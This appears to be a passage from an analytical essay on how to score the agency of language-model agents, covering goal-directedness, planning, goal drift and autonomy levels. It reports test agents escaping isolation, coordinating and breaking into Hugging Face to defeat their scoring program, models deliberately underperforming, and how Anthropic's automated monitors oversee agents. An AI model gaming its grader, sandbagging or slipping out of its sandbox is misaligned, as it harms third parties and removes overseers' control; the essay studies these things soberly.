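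They also gave five models a task description that read only "xxxx" and told them they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest known of the five, still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household environment, 36.7% in the science environment and 94.6% in the shopping environment. In household situations that suggested an obvious next step, such as standing at a shelf with a book in hand, it acted 99.7% of the time. This is weaker evidence of habit than the task swap, because a person who lost the instructions halfway through a job might also take the obvious next step. But it does show that an agent's continuing to work sensibly is poor evidence that it is consulting its goal.

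Other tests change the means available to an agent. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a test that changes the reliability of a group of tools during a session, to see whether an agent keeps using tools that no longer work well. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that people also stick with a goal long after a better one becomes available, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved in much the same way. We don't conclude from this that those people have no goals, so a fair test needs to compare agents with humans as well as with an ideal standard.

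### What the mechanism can add

Sometimes a system's design is enough to score it. Dung points out that AlphaGo runs Monte Carlo simulations, so it explores many possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. Knowing this is enough to credit it with some planning, even without watching it play. Dung also accepts training as evidence, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, typically makes the system sensitive to steps whose benefits come only later.

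Nobody programs a search procedure of this kind into a language model. Its abilities are spread over billions of learned numbers, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do. This work is called interpretability, and its best-known study relevant to planning is about rhyme. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and examined how it came to end the next line with "rabbit". They used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognisable words or ideas.

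*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes how features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. A feature could be active without having any effect, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether such features influence what the model writes. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated the feature for a chosen word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems. Either their tool missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one.

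A model can also rhyme without such a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a model that begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, it retrieves the sound it needs from the first line and finds a word that fits. A reader could not tell from the finished couplets which method had produced them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information at the line break predicts the coming rhyme better in larger open models than in smaller ones. It calls this information only "planning-compatible", because being able to read a rhyme from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses that information.

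The rhyme study is good evidence that a language model can choose a later word before writing the words that lead to it. This supports a modest score for planning, over a distance of about one line. It is little evidence of whether Codex had planned its design tool at the start of its 25-hour run. In long projects, much of the plan may be in files outside the model, as it was with Carlini's progress notes. Anyone can read those files, but what a model writes about its reasoning may not match what it does.

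Inspection can also change how we interpret a failure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, found its way through grids of walls and open squares. Probes trained on the model's internal activity reconstructed its representation of each grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from misperceiving the grid. However, the reconstructions were rough, and overall they matched the model's moves less well than the real grids did.

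The best probes also predicted the model's next move correctly about 66% of the time and its next five moves in exact order about 7% of the time. Guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time. Changing the model's behaviour was harder. When Arghal and colleagues replaced its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal had moved, its choices changed only if they replaced the activity at every layer at once.

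That result bears on Boddy and Joseph's proposal to measure and adjust agency with probes. They argue that internal readings are harder to fool than tests of outputs, because a system might manipulate its answers. They would also choose where to intervene by testing which adjustments affect behaviour most. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that a reading always means the same thing. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) examined an internal direction associated with good and bad outcomes. Further training tied that direction more closely to the model's behaviour, yet its reading for the same outcome still depended partly on what had happened earlier. A probe for goal persistence could have the same fault, in which case a regulator comparing its readings across tasks would be comparing different things.

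### The case for judging by behaviour

One argument for relying on behaviour starts from multiple realisability, which Dung lists as a virtue. He notes that children's brains differ from adults' brains, though both can be agents. He also thinks it implausible to deny agency to an AI system that behaves and functions exactly like a human. This is a good reason not to require neurons for agency, but a weaker reason to ignore mechanisms, because two systems that behave alike may still *function* differently, as the two ways of finding a rhyme do.

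A second argument is that we credit other people and animals with goals because of how they act, without looking inside their heads, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. But with people we can also rely on shared biology and upbringing, and psychologists do study inner workings when behaviour leaves a question open.

Schulz and Scheuber give the example of learned helplessness. Dogs that received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. Two theories explained this behaviour equally well. The first, which psychologists accepted for decades, was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. The second was that passivity is the default and animals learn to overcome it when they have control. Amat and colleagues tested the theories by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending their own shocks.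 A day later, in a new task, those rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second theory. Since behaviour was not enough to explain the rats' passivity, treating language models and animals alike does not require us to judge the models by behaviour alone.

### How behaviour can mislead

Behavioural tests are harder to interpret for language models than for rats, because the models' training text includes descriptions of the tests. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading stories about trauma, and less so after reading a relaxation text. They showed the materials to three models from other developers and asked how a person would score. All three predicted the rise and the fall, and their approximate size. GPT-4 may therefore have just continued the text in the way that its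 training made likely. But a model with an anxiety-like state would have given the same answers, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 had one.

A devaluation test described in words would have the same weakness, because psychology textbooks explain what a goal-directed animal does. Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing the trained agent with a "told copy", an untrained copy that receives the training history as text. If both behave alike, reading the history was enough to produce the result. Their review covers 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of text-trained models used a prediction test or a told copy to rule out this explanation.

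The philosopher Ned Block raised an older objection to scoring systems by their behaviour in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. It would converse as well as a person, but Block denied that it would be intelligent. A similar table could pass the devaluation test without weighing outcomes if it contained the entry "pellets now cause sickness: stop pressing".

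The objection holds in principle, because no finite set of correct responses *guarantees* a particular mechanism. It matters much less for real systems, because the table would have to be impossibly large. Even a 15-by-15 grid in which each square is either open or a wall has about 5 × 10⁶⁷ possible layouts. When Arghal and colleagues rotated, reflected and otherwise rearranged their randomly generated grids without making them harder, the model's performance did not change significantly, which is hard to explain by memorised layouts.

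Partial shortcuts are a more realistic concern. The same model always collected a key when it needed one to open a door. When there was no door, it still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned this association in training, since keys usually mean progress in games. A test with doors in every case would have missed this, so a good behavioural test has to include cases where the shortcut and the goal lead to different actions.

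A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with hidden goals could behave well in a test, or deliberately fail it, if that served those goals. Boddy and Joseph cite experiments in which AI systems did deliberately underperform. Success at a hard task, such as building a working compiler, is still good evidence of ability, but failure may mean that the model is hiding an ability. Tendencies are easier to fake in either direction. A model that asks permission before every risky step in a test may not do so at work. A model that failed on purpose would also be showing a kind of goal-directedness, though towards a different goal from the one the testers intended.

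### What inspection cannot settle

Even if we knew exactly how a system works, we might not know how to score it. Dung describes a disagreement with Patrick Butlin about reinforcement-learning systems that represent both the results of their actions and the value of those results. Butlin argues that such systems act for reasons, because they act on facts that count in favour of their actions given their goals. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons requires more. Because they agree about how the systems work internally, a better probe would not resolve their dispute over which capacity this amounts to.

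Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, would reject both options. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular social settings, not a quantity inside an individual. They also warn that talk of increasingly agentic AI lets companies shift blame onto their products. The warning is reasonable, and a profile should never be used to excuse a developer. But even if they are right about agency, the experiments can still test whether a system stops an action when its outcome becomes worthless, because that doesn't depend on what anyone calls the system. People have to decide how much that result should matter when they call something an agent.

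Scoring a system by its inner workings is also difficult in practice, because outside researchers can rarely examine the internal activity of the most capable commercial models. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol's behaviour but tracked changes in attention only in publicly available models. The rhyme study was possible because Anthropic was examining its own model. A finding about a small open model is at best a hint about a larger closed one, particularly if planning becomes more common as models get larger. The scaffold is often easier to inspect because it is ordinary software. Carlini's script, for instance, shows exactly what restarted his agents.

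### Which dimensions behaviour can reveal

On Dung's scale, behaviour is enough for some scores and only part of the evidence for others.

| Dimension | What behaviour can show | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness, minimal | whether the system seeks and maintains certain states | nothing |
| Goal-directedness, high | whether an action stops when its outcome loses value | a check for imitation and shortcuts |
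| Autonomy, minimal | whether the system starts without a prompt | the scaffold, to see what triggers it |
| Autonomy, high | whether it develops new behaviour and goals | its training history, to see what its designers supplied |
| Efficacy | what it changes and what people do to help | nothing, if the record of human help is complete |
| Planning | whether it reaches distant goals, even at a short-term cost | its algorithm, internal activity or written plans |
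| Acting for reasons | whether it revises its decisions flexibly | evidence of beliefs and of reflection that affects its actions |

Minimal goal-directedness can be scored without looking inside the system because Dung defines it by patterns of behaviour. Looking inside also adds little to a score for efficacy, which is about effects in the world. For planning, the length of task that an agent can complete is useful behavioural evidence, but an agent might finish a long task by reacting sensibly to each new situation without looking far ahead. Whether it planned or reacted may hardly matter to a regulator who wants to know what the agent could accomplish, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the agent intended the result.

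Acting for reasons is the hardest dimension to score. Dung is fairly optimistic, and thinks that a solid grasp of a system's behaviour, perhaps together with its algorithms, may be enough. He suggests looking at flexible decision-making, verbal reasoning, internal representations and tests of whether the system can monitor its own thinking. For language models, the verbal evidence is the most plentiful but also the easiest to produce by imitation. The model that put the phone in the drawer had correctly described its task, so a system can state a reason without acting on it. A high score would require an experiment in which changing the system's assessment of a reason changed what it did.

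## Do goals given by instruction count as an agent's own goals?

By Dung's minimal criterion, Codex had the goal of building a design tool during its 25-hour run, because attributing that goal helps us predict what it would do. For example, we could expect it to repair a failed test without knowing anything about how it works internally. The criterion does not depend on where a goal comes from. A bacterium got its goals from evolution, a chess engine got them from programmers, and Codex got this one from a user's instructions. Dung adds that goals in this sense are not just an observer's interpretation, since attributing them works only because the behaviour really has a certain pattern.

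Formosa and colleagues think this is too generous. They call the goal-directedness of current AI systems "more apparent than real", because these systems optimise outcomes that people specified in advance. They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts its behaviour to survive.

The contrast is less helpful than it looks, because the bacterium did not choose survival as its goal. Formosa and colleagues could reply that survival matters to the bacterium, which dies if it fails, whereas Codex loses nothing if the design tool crashes. That difference is real, but it concerns who benefits from a goal, not who set it. Benefiting from a goal is also a doubtful condition for having one. Pacific salmon die soon after swimming upstream to spawn, yet getting upstream is plainly what they are trying to do.

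Chai and Railton take a middle position, in which a system that relies on people's goals has a lower agency profile but can still count as an agent. People mostly supply the end goals of current AI systems, but Chai and Railton see this as a feature of those systems, not as part of what agency is. Humans and other animals form and change their end goals as well as their plans, which helps them adapt when circumstances change.

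### Four questions about a goal

These authors disagree partly because a goal can be an agent's "own" in several ways. It helps to separate four questions:

- Origin: where did the goal come from?
- Control: does the goal determine what the system does?
- Persistence: does the system keep pursuing the goal despite obstacles, distractions and pressure?
- Revision: can the system change or refuse the goal for a reason?

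A goal can count as an agent's own by some criteria and not by others. A girl who practises the piano only because her parents insist has a goal that came from outside, and she may drop it as soon as they leave the house. An addict's craving comes from inside him and controls much of what he does, and he may be unable to give it up even though he wishes he could. The craving scores well on origin, control and persistence, but it is the goal he would be most likely to disown.

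Dung's goal-directedness dimension covers control and persistence. He covers where goals come from under a separate dimension, autonomy, where a high score requires a system to develop new goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. Codex is hard to score by this rule. OpenAI presumably did not train Codex to build that particular tool, so the goal didn't come from its designer, but Codex didn't develop the goal either, because a user supplied it.

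van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also care about origin, since they require that things be "up to" an agent. They give the example of a Mars rover, which decides neither whether to explore nor how. They make the same point about AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Codex fits this description only halfway. Whether to build a design tool was not up to Codex, but many of the details of how to build it were.

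Formosa and colleagues focus mainly on where an agent's goals come from and whether the agent can revise them. They argue that a fully autonomous agent must be able to generate, modify and prioritise its own goals. A system that doesn't meet this requirement could still have goals that control its behaviour.

### Employees, soldiers and hunger

The fact that someone else gave an agent a goal doesn't by itself show that the goal isn't the agent's own. Most of what people do on a working day is for goals that others gave them. If an accountant prepares a tax return because her manager asked for it, it would be odd to say she isn't trying to prepare it. Likewise, a soldier who digs a trench under orders still digs it on purpose.

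However, the accountant took on the task because it serves other goals she has. She wants to earn her salary and keep her good reputation, and perhaps she likes getting the figures right. These goals explain why she works carefully when nobody is checking. They also limit what she will do, since she might refuse to hide a client's income, and she would stop preparing the return if she left the firm.

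The soldier has less freedom. A conscript may not want to be in the army and may obey only to avoid punishment. But avoiding punishment is an end of his own, and he might still refuse an order to shoot prisoners. If a man had no further ends and did whatever the last person to speak to him had asked, we would hesitate to call any of those goals his own, even if he did each task well.

To resemble the accountant more than this man, an AI agent needs something that plays the part of these further ends. The best candidates are the standing dispositions that a model acquires in training and brings to every task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, point out that developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may also train them to keep answers short and finish promptly. Such dispositions partly fill the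 role of the accountant's ends, because they help explain why a model takes on a task at all and lead it to refuse some requests.

The analogy is weakest for helpfulness. The accountant wants money for her rent whichever firm employs her, so her goal doesn't depend on the task. A disposition to be helpful, however, is largely a disposition to adopt whatever goal the user supplies. A model with only that disposition would closely resemble the man who obeys the last speaker.

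Refusals are better evidence that a model has goals of its own, because a model that refuses can be acting against the wishes of the person instructing it. Chai and Railton report that from the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures resist adult requests they see as harmful or unfair. They think children need this independence to be safe, since some adults are mistaken or malicious, and that AI agents will need something similar.

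A model that refuses to help with a crime behaves like these children, but it may only be following a standing instruction from its developer. One way to find out is to test it on harmful requests unlike any in its training and on harmless requests with alarming wording. If it refused only the harmful ones, it would be responding to the harm rather than to familiar phrases.

These dispositions also came from outside the system. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severely oppressive socialisation, because training imposes values on a system that cannot critically revise them. The comparison gives us good reason to doubt that such systems govern themselves, but little reason to deny that they have goals. Suppose a woman's upbringing has taught her that her purpose in life is to serve her husband. We may doubt that this value is authentically hers,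 but serving him is still one of her goals, and we couldn't explain how she spends her days without it.

Evolved drives support the same conclusion. Nobody chooses to be hungry, but looking for food is still the hungry person's own goal. Chai and Railton do see an important difference between evolution and training in what each tends to produce. Human evolution favoured dispositions to cooperate, whereas models learn from human text without undergoing that selection. We therefore can't assume that a model which takes on tasks like an employee also has an employee's inhibitions.

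### How much of its ability does a model use?

Everitt and colleagues set out to measure control. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier researchers had often measured it by how well a system performed, which makes a system that cannot do a task look the same as one that isn't making much effort. Everitt and colleagues instead compare a model's results with what it could have achieved:

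goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (achievable result − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. The random result is what a system would get by choosing its actions at random, and the achievable result is the best that a system with the model's abilities could get. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its relevant abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had misjudged its abilities.

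In one of the tasks, a model has to divide some blocks into two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible. One version used three blocks, measuring 9.35 cm, 7.91 cm and 6.39 cm. Any two of them together are taller than the third, so the lower tower is always the single block, and choosing at random gives an average height of 7.88 cm. Suppose a model is able to find the best arrangement every time, which would give 9.35 cm, but averages only 8.60 cm. Its score is (8.60 − 7.88) ÷ (9.35 − 7.88), or about 0.49. A weaker model that averaged 8.60 cm would score 1 if that was the best it could do.

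Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. They asked the model to list possible arrangements, work out the height of the lower tower and pick the best arrangement from a list. They then used simulations to estimate the result a model with those skills could achieve on the whole task. In other versions of the task, the model also had to measure the blocks or build the towers.

Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The shortfall was clearest when the models had to measure the blocks. Each measurement was inaccurate, and the models had been told they could repeat it without limit. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro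 measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

Everitt and colleagues considered whether the models had lost track in longer conversations. When they gave the Gemini models the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

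It is less clear that the stable property is a lack of motivation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stops measuring early may be acting on a trained disposition to finish promptly. They compare this to how people and animals always trade off their explicit goals against background goals such as saving energy. If so, a low score shows that another goal competes with the instructed one, rather than that the model has no goals.

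Some failures don't look like a trade-off. In one recorded run, a model correctly worked out which of three blocks should stand alone, then stacked that block on another. When the environment added an irrelevant encyclopaedia passage about language models, the model praised the "explanation" and announced that its task was complete. The run ended with the worst of the three possible arrangements. The test also changed some of the model's actions at random, but the model itself chose to stack the wrong block.

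These scores are for 2025 models without scaffolds. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies. The scores therefore can't be applied to 2026 agents, though the same method could be used to score them.

### Goal drift

More recent evidence on persistence comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), who studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time, in *Technical Report*. They put language models in charge of a fictional company's investments, with a standing instruction such as to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The models then received news articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders that pushed them towards the opposite goal without directly telling them to switch.

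Arike and colleagues measured the share of its available money that each model put into investments that fitted its goal, both with and without pressure. The drift score was the difference between the two, so a fall from 80% without pressure to 60% with it gave a score of 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instruction simply told them to maximise profits, and were much lower when it also stressed that this was their only goal. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

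*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models hardly drifted over 30 simulated quarters, even under pressure. The 2025 scores therefore no longer describe how well models resist persuasion.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Each new model could see what GPT-4o mini had done and was still instructed to maximise profits. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, an open model, generally continued the drift and often made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini pursued it consistently. After a longer handover, in which GPT-4o mini had first followed a temporary environmental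 goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time. Most of the others put new money into profitable companies but failed to sell the environmental shares they already held.

A human manager who takes over a badly run fund may also be slow to sell her predecessor's holdings, but she would normally sell once she noticed the problem, and several of these models apparently did notice it. The result matters for longer projects because scaffolds often give an agent a record of earlier work, as Carlini's progress files did. A model that keeps to its goal when it starts afresh may be less reliable when the record shows someone pursuing a different goal.

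Persistence can also hinder revision. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the standing instruction after 15 quarters from maximising profits to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profits, while Claude's reasoning version usually switched. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that kept going had missed the change or disregarded it. The models that switched did better as assistants, but they didn't revise the goal in the sense that matters for ownership, because someone else had changed it.

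An agent can get a higher drift score for using good judgement. Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where they had a standing instruction to put insured patients first. Messages from administrators and the deaths of critically ill patients pushed the agents towards treating the sickest first. If an agent moved a dying patient ahead of an insured patient with a minor complaint, its drift score went up. A nurse who did the same would be departing from a bad instruction for a good reason. Researchers would have to check what made the agent change its mind, and whether it would do the same in similar cases, to tell good judgement from forgetfulness or suggestibility.

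### An aim that nobody set

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

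The trouble usually started with agents that OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They formed a common aim of making the automated scoring program pass them anyway. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring program worked rather than to steal answers.

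Attributing this aim to the agents explains their behaviour much better than the instructions they received. Within hours, they had found an illegitimate way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up. Their behaviour makes sense if they wanted a passing score and had a false belief about what they needed to get one, and that is enough for a goal on Dung's minimal criterion.

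It is harder to decide whether the goal was their own. It was arguably only a sub-goal of the tasks OpenAI gave the agents, since a passing score is the usual sign that a task is complete, but that doesn't settle whose goal it was. Suppose a student who can't answer the exam questions breaks into the school office to find out how the teacher will mark them. His wish to pass may have come from his parents, but the burglary was his own idea, and neither they nor the school wanted it. The agents' goal was their own in the same limited sense. They arrived at it themselves, and it went against what their principal wanted. This doesn't show that they would endorse the goal if they examined it.

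Some of the agents' behaviour is also hard to explain as a means to completing their own tasks. Several ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances, to get information for the group. The sacrifice was sometimes small, because the agents organising the experiments looked for others with little budget left, and told at least one that it no longer had a score to lose. Still, METR found a general inclination to help "peers", which looks more like a standing disposition than a plan for one task.

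METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. Before its report appeared, it had called for independent investigations of the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them, The Decoder reported. Without such an investigation, we don't know whether the agents had learned to seek passing scores for their own sake, to help anyone who asked, or something else.

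The incident is more revealing about refusal. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and unethical, but this rarely stopped them. They joined in because they thought it would be useful to the group. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly took part. These findings should be treated with caution because the researchers had to rely heavily on AI tools to read so many records. The main model involved was also an unreleased one that OpenAI itself called "highly persistent", so agents built on other models might have refused more often.

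### How current agents score

The scores below are judgements about the language-model agents of 2026, on an ordinal scale of low, moderate and high. The evidence on control and persistence is good enough to say that an instructed goal can be an agent's own in the sense that it guides what the agent does, which is all Dung's minimal level of goal-directedness requires. The low score for revision doesn't undermine this, but it means that agents have seldom been shown to make an instructed goal their own as the accountant does, by accepting it for the sake of other ends and being ready to give it up when it conflicts with them.

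| Question | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | low for end goals, moderate for sub-goals | people usually set the ends, while agents choose many of the means and occasionally form aims that nobody wanted |
| Control | moderate | the instructed goal predicts much of what agents do, but trained dispositions and records of earlier actions compete with it |
| Persistence | high for the most resistant models, moderate for others | newer models withstand pressure, but many continue the drift of an agent they take over from |
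| Revision | low | models refuse some requests, but most of the agents in the July incident acted against an objection they had recognised |

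## Is working without supervision the same as governing oneself?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves for days with no person directing them, which makes them look highly autonomous. But most of those that METR examined also joined an attack that agents had recognised as unethical, which makes them look hardly autonomous at all. Both impressions can be right because an agent can have a lot of operational autonomy, for which engineers have several scales, but little self-governance, which is the ability to examine and revise one's own goals.

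### Levels of supervision

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel modelled their six levels of autonomy on those for self-driving cars. The levels describe how much a system does alone and how much it leaves to its principal.

| Level | What the system does alone | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | nothing | dictates every action |
| A.1, restricted | a single automated task | directly oversees everything else |
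| A.2, partial | a range of automated tasks | stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | most tasks | gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | all tasks in certain circumstances | keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5, full | all tasks | nothing |

The meaning of A.4 is fairly clear for a car, because driving is one activity and engineers can state the circumstances, such as a mapped city in good weather. "All tasks" is much vaguer for a general-purpose agent, since nobody has a list of everything people might ask of it. An agent's level depends on the kind of work as well as on the system. Codex arguably reached A.4 when it built its design tool, because it had a specification, a repository to itself and ways of checking its work. If a company put the same system in charge of its payroll, a person would probably still have to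 settle the important questions, which would make it A.3.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Its running example is an agent that helps with a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. At the first level, the user is an operator, who does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds. At the second, the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. At the third, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the research but asks the user which topics deserve a closer look. At the fourth, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it needs something such as a password or permission for a consequential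 step. At the fifth, the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

The model and its tools are the same at all five levels, so the essay treats autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can use only a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all day unsupervised.

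Claude Code shows how quickly such a decision can change an agent's level. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reported that Anthropic was making "auto mode" the default for most subscribers from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, would approve most of Claude Code's actions instead of the user. The user moves from approver towards observer, though the model's abilities don't change. How people access a model also matters. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses of Claude through its programming interface followed a pattern of automation, compared with about half of uses on the Claude website.

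Autonomy and capability are harder to separate when someone tries to measure them. The Knight essay proposes a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then testers add a little more user involvement each round until the agent succeeds often enough. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level. An agent designed to work without ever consulting a user would therefore miss the fifth level if it failed half its tasks. The result depends both on how much the agent's design makes it consult people and on how much it needs their help, so a capable agent designed to consult people often could get the same score as a less capable one that needs their help.

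### Starting without an invitation

Dung compares ChatGPT, which waits for a prompt, to a television that stays off until somebody turns it on. Many AI agents now run on a schedule or in a continuous loop, so they might meet his criterion for minimal autonomy.

An agent can run on a schedule without initiating its own work. If a user has an agent summarise her email at six every evening, it is still responding to her request, though she wrote it in advance, and it initiates no more than ChatGPT does. If the schedule only starts the agent, which then reads its notes and works out what needs doing, she has decided when it acts but left open much of what it does. Carlini's compiler project was close to this second case, since his script restarted the agents and they picked their own next sub-task.

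Dung credits video-game programs with minimal autonomy because they keep acting in the virtual world without further prompting, even though a person has to launch the game. By that standard, an agent working in a continuous loop also has minimal autonomy. The July agents are a stronger case, because OpenAI meant them to work in isolation but they began contacting one another. Dung's verdict still applies to a chatbot that only answers questions, but no longer to the most independent agents built on the same kind of model.

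Everything these agents did goes back to a person's instruction, but a first instruction can determine very little of what follows. A request for the capital of Peru determines almost everything about the answer, while "Write a compiler" leaves open two weeks of decisions. It seems reasonable to give more credit for initiative in the second case, although a system either meets Dung's minimal level or doesn't.

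Language models are hard to judge against his high level, which depends on how much a system has learned and how much its designer supplied. A model has learned almost everything it knows from text, whereas programmers wrote much of the knowledge in older chess engines by hand. Yet the developer selected the text and designed the further training, and the model's weights normally stop changing before anyone uses it. One could count the training as learning about the world or as an elaborate way to build knowledge into a product.

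Dung's more specific condition, that a system can develop goals its designer did not intend, is easier to apply. The July agents met it when they formed their shared aim. Dung is measuring independence from the designer, which can be dangerous, so a failure of control can raise a system's score. New goals don't usually last, however, and that is a better reason to withhold the top score than the failure of control. A cat that develops a taste for tuna keeps it for years, while an agent normally loses what it picked up in a session unless it saved a note or somebody used the record to train the model further.

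### How closely people supervise agents now

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which in September 2026 introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

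By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and it led or collaborated on more than 90%. None reached AL5, the level at which an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

These figures rest heavily on Claude's own judgement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A modest bias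 in the ratings would not explain such a large rise, but the exact figure of 26% deserves less confidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, which is related to but different from how closely people supervise the AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The assessment therefore can't replace an independent check of the levels.

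"Leads" is a slightly misleading word for AL4, because a person who leads a research project usually has a say in what it is for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees progress from fixing faults that someone else has specified, to designing an approach to a given goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. AL4 can cover the first two kinds of work, and AL5 would also include the third. Even that would fall short of self-governance, because an AI could choose which weakness of its successor to repair next without ever being able to consider whether building a successor was a good idea.

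People also supervise individual actions much less than the phrase "while a human supervises" suggests. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked all their actions before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to humans. Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two records in every thousand, which implies that it reviews 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see about one record in every one to two million through this channel, though employees can also look at the work of agents they have started.

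An agent that works without human supervision may still be supervised by another AI system or some other mechanism, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count this as external control. Under their definition, an agent whose every action must pass an automated check has not reached A.5, even if no person ever reviews those actions.

Long tasks still often require human intervention. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents had needed it in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In most of those tasks, then, the user was at least an approver rather than an observer.

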